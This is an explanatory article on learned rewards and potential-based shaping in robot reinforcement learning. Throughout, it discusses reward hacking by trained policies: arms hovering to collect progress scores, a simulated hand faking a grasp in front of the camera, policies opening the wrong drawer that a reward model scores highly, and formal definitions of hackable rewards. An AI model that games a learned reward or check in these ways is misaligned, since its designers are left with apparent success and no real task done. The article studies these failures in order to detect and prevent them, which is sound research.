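Yang and colleagues' main safeguard is a separate network that must confirm a stable grasp before the stage can advance. The gripper takes up a small part of the image, so the stage network can easily mistake a closed empty hand for one that holds the object. When they removed the grasp network in two simulated tasks, the score advanced to the next stage too early, and the arm often carried an empty gripper to the target or dropped the object on the way. The robot was exploiting a learned progress score. If the same faulty score had been used as a potential, the trip with the empty gripper would have brought no lasting gain, although it could still have slowed the search for a real grasp.

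They also guard against unfamiliar images by resetting the stage to zero, whereas *Robo-Dopamine* keeps the last reliable score. Each choice suits the way the method computes reward. If the score is used directly as the reward, holding it at 0.9 would give the arm 0.9 per step for staying out of sight, so zero is safer. With a potential, holding the score adds no reward, but a sudden drop to zero would subtract 0.9 in one step for what may be a brief visual glitch.

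This reward outperformed two earlier image-based rewards on all 14 simulated tasks. On the three tasks with published figures, it matched hand-written dense rewards for pulling a cube (96% success for both) and pushing one (94% against 93%), but reached only 63% against 96% for picking one up, the only one of the three that requires grasping. The success reward alone reached at most 1% on any of the three. On a real robot, Yang and colleagues used their reward only to score recorded videos, not to train a policy. It stayed low on failures such as a dropped object, where the two earlier rewards stayed high. Yang and colleagues neither claim nor test policy invariance.

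Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, worked on the training data instead. They built a simulator pipeline that deliberately makes a robot fail, for example by shifting the grasp point so the fingers close on air, or by twisting the arm in transit until the object falls. The progress score in these recordings rises until the mistake and then declines. Together with recordings from other sources, the dataset contained nearly 27,000 episodes. The resulting model's average error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.131 when trained without the failures and 0.230 for the best earlier model. On recordings from real robots the error was still 0.259, so the model could easily score a true progress of 0.6 as 0.9.

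In simulation, Fang and colleagues add the score to the success reward after every five actions, weighted by five divided by the maximum episode length. The added rewards therefore total at most 1 over a full episode. An arm that stalls at a score of 0.9 for the whole episode earns at most 0.9, less than it would earn by succeeding. On the real robot, they use the score minus 1 as the reward, but don't subtract the 1 on the last step if the task is complete.

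These limits remove the most extreme exploits, but they don't guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy. In the grasp example, the arm has a score of 0.9 when it is beside the object, and a failed attempt loses the object permanently. The table shows the minimum probability of success at which attempting the grasp immediately is better than hovering the whole time.

| Reward | Attempting is better if p is above |
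|---|---|
| Success reward plus the score as a potential, zero at the end | 0 |
| Score at every step, success pays 1 and ends the episode | Never |
| Score at every step, success goes on paying 1 per step | 0.9 |
| Success reward plus the scaled score, whole episode left | About 0.9 |
| Success reward plus the scaled score, a tenth of the episode left | About 0.09 |
| −1 plus the score, penalties continue after a failure | About 0.9 |

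The last row is the most surprising, because a penalty of 1 per step would be safe here by itself. Hovering would be penalized as much as having lost the object, so any chance of success would be worth taking. Adding the score reduces the penalty for hovering to 0.1 per step but leaves the penalty for a lost object at 1, which discourages a risky grasp.

Most of the tasks in these experiments are more forgiving than the grasp example because the arm can usually try again after a miss, which may be why the rewards worked as well as they did. On a standard set of simulated tasks, Fang and colleagues report results competitive with or better than those from the success reward alone. On the real robot, with the score added, success rose from 6 to 8 out of 10 for stacking cups and from 4 to 7 out of 10 for putting a ball in a basket. With so few trials, chance alone could easily produce differences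 of this size. Fang and colleagues did not look for exploits, so it isn't clear whether their policies ever delayed success to collect more of the score.

### Rewarding resemblance to past successes

*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* does without a progress model. A classifier learns to tell steps of the robot's own successful episodes from steps of its failed ones. If f is the probability it gives that a step belongs to a success, the reward is

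reward = success + λ × log[ f / (1 − f) ]

where λ sets the weight and the program cuts the logarithm off at −β and β. A step that is more common in successes earns a positive reward, and one that is more common in failures a negative one. The classifier goes on learning throughout training, as new episodes come in.

The paper proves that any policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes the success rate, although the reward is not potential-based. The proof covers only deterministic environments, so it doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem that such a reward must fail in some environment. It also assumes that the classifier matches exact counts of past steps. Under these conditions, an action that has led to success once can always lead to success again from the same state.

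Real grasps are less predictable. Suppose a robot has one attempt per episode and can choose between two grasps. It has tried the first once and succeeded, though this grasp works only 30% of the time. It has tried the second ten times and succeeded six times, which matches its true success rate of 60%. The first grasp has never appeared in a failed episode, so the logarithm in its reward takes the maximum value β. With λ = 0.1 and β = 5, the first grasp earns an average reward of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and the second about 0.58, so the reward favours the worse grasp.

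Continued training would correct this. After 100 attempts with 30 successes, the first grasp would be worth about 0.29 and the second about 0.71. Updating the classifier mattered in the experiments, where a variant that took its examples of success only from episodes before training began did worse on the simulated tasks in which the robot improved an existing policy.

The method was fast on most of those tasks. On 16 kitchen tasks, it reached final success rates above 80%. On three harder tasks, which involved moving objects from a counter to a cabinet, it reached about 90%, while the alternatives did not improve. It roughly halved the number of steps that π₀, a large pretrained robot policy, needed to reach 90% success on four tasks. On a real arm, it passed 80% on all three tasks, two of which the robot did not learn from the success reward alone. On the kitchen tasks, the classifier also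 outperformed a reward based on a general vision-language model's estimate of the rate of progress.

Of the systems discussed here, this one comes closest to testing invariance, since its researchers set out to check whether the best policy for the new reward also maximises success. Their evidence is the high final success rates, which show that training did not end in an exploit. However, the robots could have missed a behaviour that earns more reward. A better test would compare the total rewards of a hovering arm and one that finishes, as in the previous section.

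A classifier that keeps learning has an advantage over a fixed progress model when an arm stalls beside the object. The stalled arm produces failed episodes full of hovering, and after training on them the classifier soon stops giving hovering a positive reward. A fixed model would keep scoring the same position 0.9, so preventing the robot from learning to hover would depend entirely on how the program turns that score into a reward.

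## When the task reward itself is wrong

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best for the task reward R, whatever R is. If the success detector rewards something that isn't a success, a policy that is optimal because of that error remains optimal after shaping.

Suppose the arm in the grasp example has a third action, which moves the gripper in front of the camera so that it seems to hold the object. The detector reports success for this fake nine times in ten, while a real attempt works one time in ten, and either action ends the episode. Under R, the fake has an expected return of 0.9 and the attempt 0.1. With Φ = 0.9 beside the object and zero at the end, these returns become 0 and −0.8. The fake is better by 0.8 with or without shaping, and no other potential can change that, because shaping subtracts the same number from both returns.

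A faulty detector can also bring back hovering. Suppose it checks every camera image, pays 1 and ends the episode when it sees a success, and is wrong about a fraction f of the images of a hovering arm. If these errors are independent, hovering until one occurs is worth

f / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − f))

With f at 1%, hovering is worth about 0.50, five times the value of an attempt at p = 0.1. Hovering is better once f exceeds about 1 in 900, or one false alarm every 36 seconds at 40 milliseconds per step. In practice, errors are rarely independent, because successive images of a motionless arm are nearly identical. The detector may be wrong every time the arm is in a particular position, even if it is never wrong in another, and the policy then only has to find the position that triggers the error.

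### The hand in front of the camera

The fake grasp has a precedent in research on learning rewards from human judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the hand-written reward with one learned from these judgements. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one, a program fits a reward function to these choices, and the robot trains on that function. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 such judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

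On a grasping task whose reward was learned from human evaluators' choices, the simulated hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, stresses that the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint. The learned reward may have matched their choices perfectly, since they were fooled. A better shaping potential would only have brought the hand to the same spot sooner. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

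Vision-language models now often act as the evaluator, and they make similar mistakes. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks using only a model's progress scores as the reward. When the scores came from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, many of the failed policies had high scores and almost no true success. The researchers reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by main cause. False detection of success, such as mistaking a hidden object for a lifted one, was the main cause in 42% of cases for GPT-5 and 9% for the researchers' own model, which was trained partly on failed attempts. Their model's most common error was missing brief events such as the first contact, which leaves a robot with too little reward to learn from but doesn't teach it to fake success.

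Schroeder and colleagues also tried potential-based shaping, but found that using the score directly as the reward was sufficient. A potential could not have been the only reward in any case. If R is zero everywhere, every policy has the same shaped return, −Φ(start), so the return gives no basis for choosing among them.

### One model for guidance and goal

In *Robo-Dopamine*, the task reward comes from the same progress model as the potential. An attempt counts as a success as soon as the model's estimate of progress reaches 0.95, so nobody has to watch the robot and label the outcome.

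*Robo-Dopamine* counts a pose that scores 0.95 as a finished task and gives it a reward of 1, even if the score is wrong. The arm can exploit this error, and shaping preserves the exploit. A wrong score of 0.94 could slow learning but would give the arm no lasting benefit, because it doesn't trigger the task reward. The same would be true of a wrong score of 0.95 if a separate, correct success detector decided when the task was finished.

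The published accuracy figures are of little help in estimating how often this happens. The model correctly judged 167 of 180 recorded attempts (92.8%), including 56 of 60 at stacking blocks, 54 of 60 at folding clothes and 57 of 60 at clearing a desk. But this test used a different rule from training, counting an attempt as a success if its final score was above 0.8 and its average score over the last third was above 0.6. The second condition screens out a momentary spike, which the training rule would reward. The training rule has a stricter threshold, so it may produce fewer false successes per image, but it is applied to many more images. The paper doesn't report how many of the 13 errors were false successes. The recordings were also balanced between outcomes, whereas training favours attempts the model overrates.

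The optional consistency check, which holds the score steady when the forward and backward estimates disagree, also gives some protection here, because a score that doesn't move can't cross the threshold. But it measures disagreement relative to the average estimate, so it is most lenient near the end of the task. With the same gap of 0.10, estimates of 0.15 and 0.25 give an update a weight of 0.007, while estimates of 0.90 and 1.00 give it a weight of 0.80. *Robo-Dopamine* justifies this on the grounds that precise guidance is important early on. That is reasonable for a potential, but a success detector needs to be strictest at the top of the scale. A separate detector using another camera or sensor would be less likely to make the same errors as the potential.

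### Success and error rising together

*Robometer* (2026), which introduced a reward model of the same name, reports that an earlier model, RoboReward, often gave its top score when the robot handled the wrong object. A robot trained on those scores often dropped a piece of corn into the dish rack instead of the pot. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that Robometer has the same weakness and that the usual checks don't reveal it.

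They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several, and trained it from the same starting policy with different rewards. The table shows how often it opened the middle drawer and how often it opened the upper one instead.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| True success, read from the simulator | 31.1% | 15.7% |
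| Robometer, with the other drawers put back | 31.3% | 16.0% |

The problem carried over to a real arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% with policies trained in simulation on Robometer, and 10.0% with those trained on true success.

Training with Robometer made both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common, a problem that the success rate alone would not have revealed. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but this fell to 54% when the failure was a wrong drawer. The overall accuracy was high because most of the untrained robot's failures achieved nothing and were easy to recognise. The average score over all attempts was 0.32, compared with 0.64 for the right drawer and 0.61 for the wrong one. Training shifts a policy towards whatever scores higher than the attempts it can replace,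 so attempts that had achieved nothing gave way to both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

The training recipe published with Robometer ends an episode once the model's predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. On the drawer task, 89% of the wrong-drawer episodes exceeded this threshold, but only 73% of the real successes did. If the task reward R were 1 whenever an episode exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, then at those rates always opening the wrong drawer would have an expected reward of 0.89, compared with 0.73 for always opening the right one. Adding potential-based shaping would still leave the wrong drawer ranked higher.

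Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by putting every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, rendering the images again, and scoring the new images. This needs a simulator but no labels. They also propose a check before training, in which a person or program labels a few hundred attempts by the untrained policy and compares the average scores for each outcome. In all nine of their studies, the check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase.

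### When one reward can stand in for another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal account of when it is safe to train on one reward in place of another. If J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under two rewards, the pair is hackable when there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement under one reward and makes things worse under the other.

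One published example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom looks safer because, as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, it never ranks two plans in the opposite order to the owner.

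That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans just the kitchen, and another cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing. The first earns 0 and is worth 1 to the owner, while the second earns 0.5 but is worth only 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if random policies are allowed, two rewards can avoid every such conflict only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. This is because an expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Random policies can vary those frequencies smoothly, so two sums with genuinely different weights will put some pair of policies in opposite orders. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, but exceptions to the result always exist for a finite list of policies.

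Potential-based shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it doesn't change how policies rank. The shaped reward is therefore hackable with respect to what the designer wants if and only if the detector's reward is.

Almost any learned detector will fail the test, but a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a disagreement even between two policies that training would never reach. They still conclude that engineers should use learned rewards to train policies in a controlled setting and validate the results before deployment.

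A less strict standard is that the best policies stay the same. Skalse and colleagues' other 2022 paper, on invariance, classifies the changes to a reward that meet this standard. They include multiplying the reward by a positive number. A detector that misses 30% of successes, whatever the grasp, multiplies every policy's return by 0.7, provided the episode ends whether or not the success is detected. Misses that depend on the grasp can change which policy is best. Suppose one grasp works 60% of the time but hides the object from the camera, so the detector misses 30% of its successes. It earns 0.42 on average, less than the 0.50 earned by a visible grasp that works 50% of the time and is always detected when it succeeds.

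Another harmless change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average. At p = 0.1, paying 0.1 for every grasp attempt has the same average as paying 1 for each success. In a known environment, the full set consists of every reward R′ for which some function Ψ satisfies

average over s′ of [ R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under R. Here Ψ acts as the optimal value function of the new reward. The fake grasp passes this test only if the detector accepts it less often than a real attempt works, so the same detector could be safe for a skilled arm and unsafe for a beginner.

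Potential-based shaping and positive scaling preserve the best policies in every environment, but other changes to the reward may not. A reward whose averages are right only for a simulator's dynamics could make any policy look optimal on a real robot whose actions have different outcomes.

### Whether a success check is easier to get right

Potential-based shaping still arguably leaves the designer with a smaller problem. A success detector only has to separate success from failure, and a person can audit it by watching the episodes it accepted. A dense reward has to be right in every state and balance its terms correctly, as the flipped Lego brick showed. OpenAI describes the backflip as simple to judge but challenging to specify. The team spent two hours writing a reward for it by hand and got a less elegant flip.

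The reply is convincing when the task itself produces a clear sign of success. In one *Robo-Dopamine* task, a bulb lights up after the robot inserts a battery and flips a switch. Whether a part is fully inserted is harder to judge from a camera image, although in simulation a program can read the depth directly. On real robots, *PAKT* (2026) uses a separate image classifier for each of four assembly tasks, including peg and computer-memory insertion, because success looks different in each. The reward is 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. The last millimetre may be out of view, and Schroeder and colleagues found that a model's judgement of whether a part is fully inserted can be uncertain when only one viewpoint shows it. *Robo-Dopamine* lists touch and the click of a latch as signals to add in future.

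Folding has the opposite problem. The camera may show the whole towel, but "fold it neatly" has no exact meaning, so someone has to decide how crooked a fold may be. All four general-purpose models in the *Robo-Dopamine* test did worst on folding, though only by a few attempts out of 60. If every fold that passes earns a reward of 1, the robot gains nothing by folding more neatly than the threshold requires.

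A robot can often check whether it has grasped an object by trying to lift it. *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) tested a score based on grasp geometry by carrying out 1,000 grasps in simulation. A grasp counted as successful only if the gripper raised the object 5 to 10 cm and held it stably. Of the 292 grasps that scored at least 0.8, 21 failed, and of the 369 that scored below 0.5, 29 succeeded. A detector that required such a lift would also have exposed the robot that only appeared to grasp the object by placing its hand in front of the camera.

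Audits have to continue during training, because the robot may reach situations that the detector has never seen. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) asks the user to label a modest number of new states as training goes on. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, describes an automatic alternative that adds every state the robot visits to the detector's examples of failure, but once the robot starts to succeed, this also labels its real successes as failures. Both methods change R during training. A potential can change safely if the program pairs the old and new values correctly, but a new detector defines a new task, so the program has to recompute any stored rewards.

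If a person watches 60 randomly chosen episodes that the detector accepted and finds no false successes, the false-success rate among accepted episodes is probably below 5%, though only for the policy that produced them. The person may also miss some false successes. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), which examined only simulated episodes that the robot had marked as successful, notes that false successes are harder to find than ordinary failures. In simulation, measurements of the robot's own motion could separate false successes from real ones, but the differences in speed were about one part in a thousand, too small for a real robot's sensors to detect.
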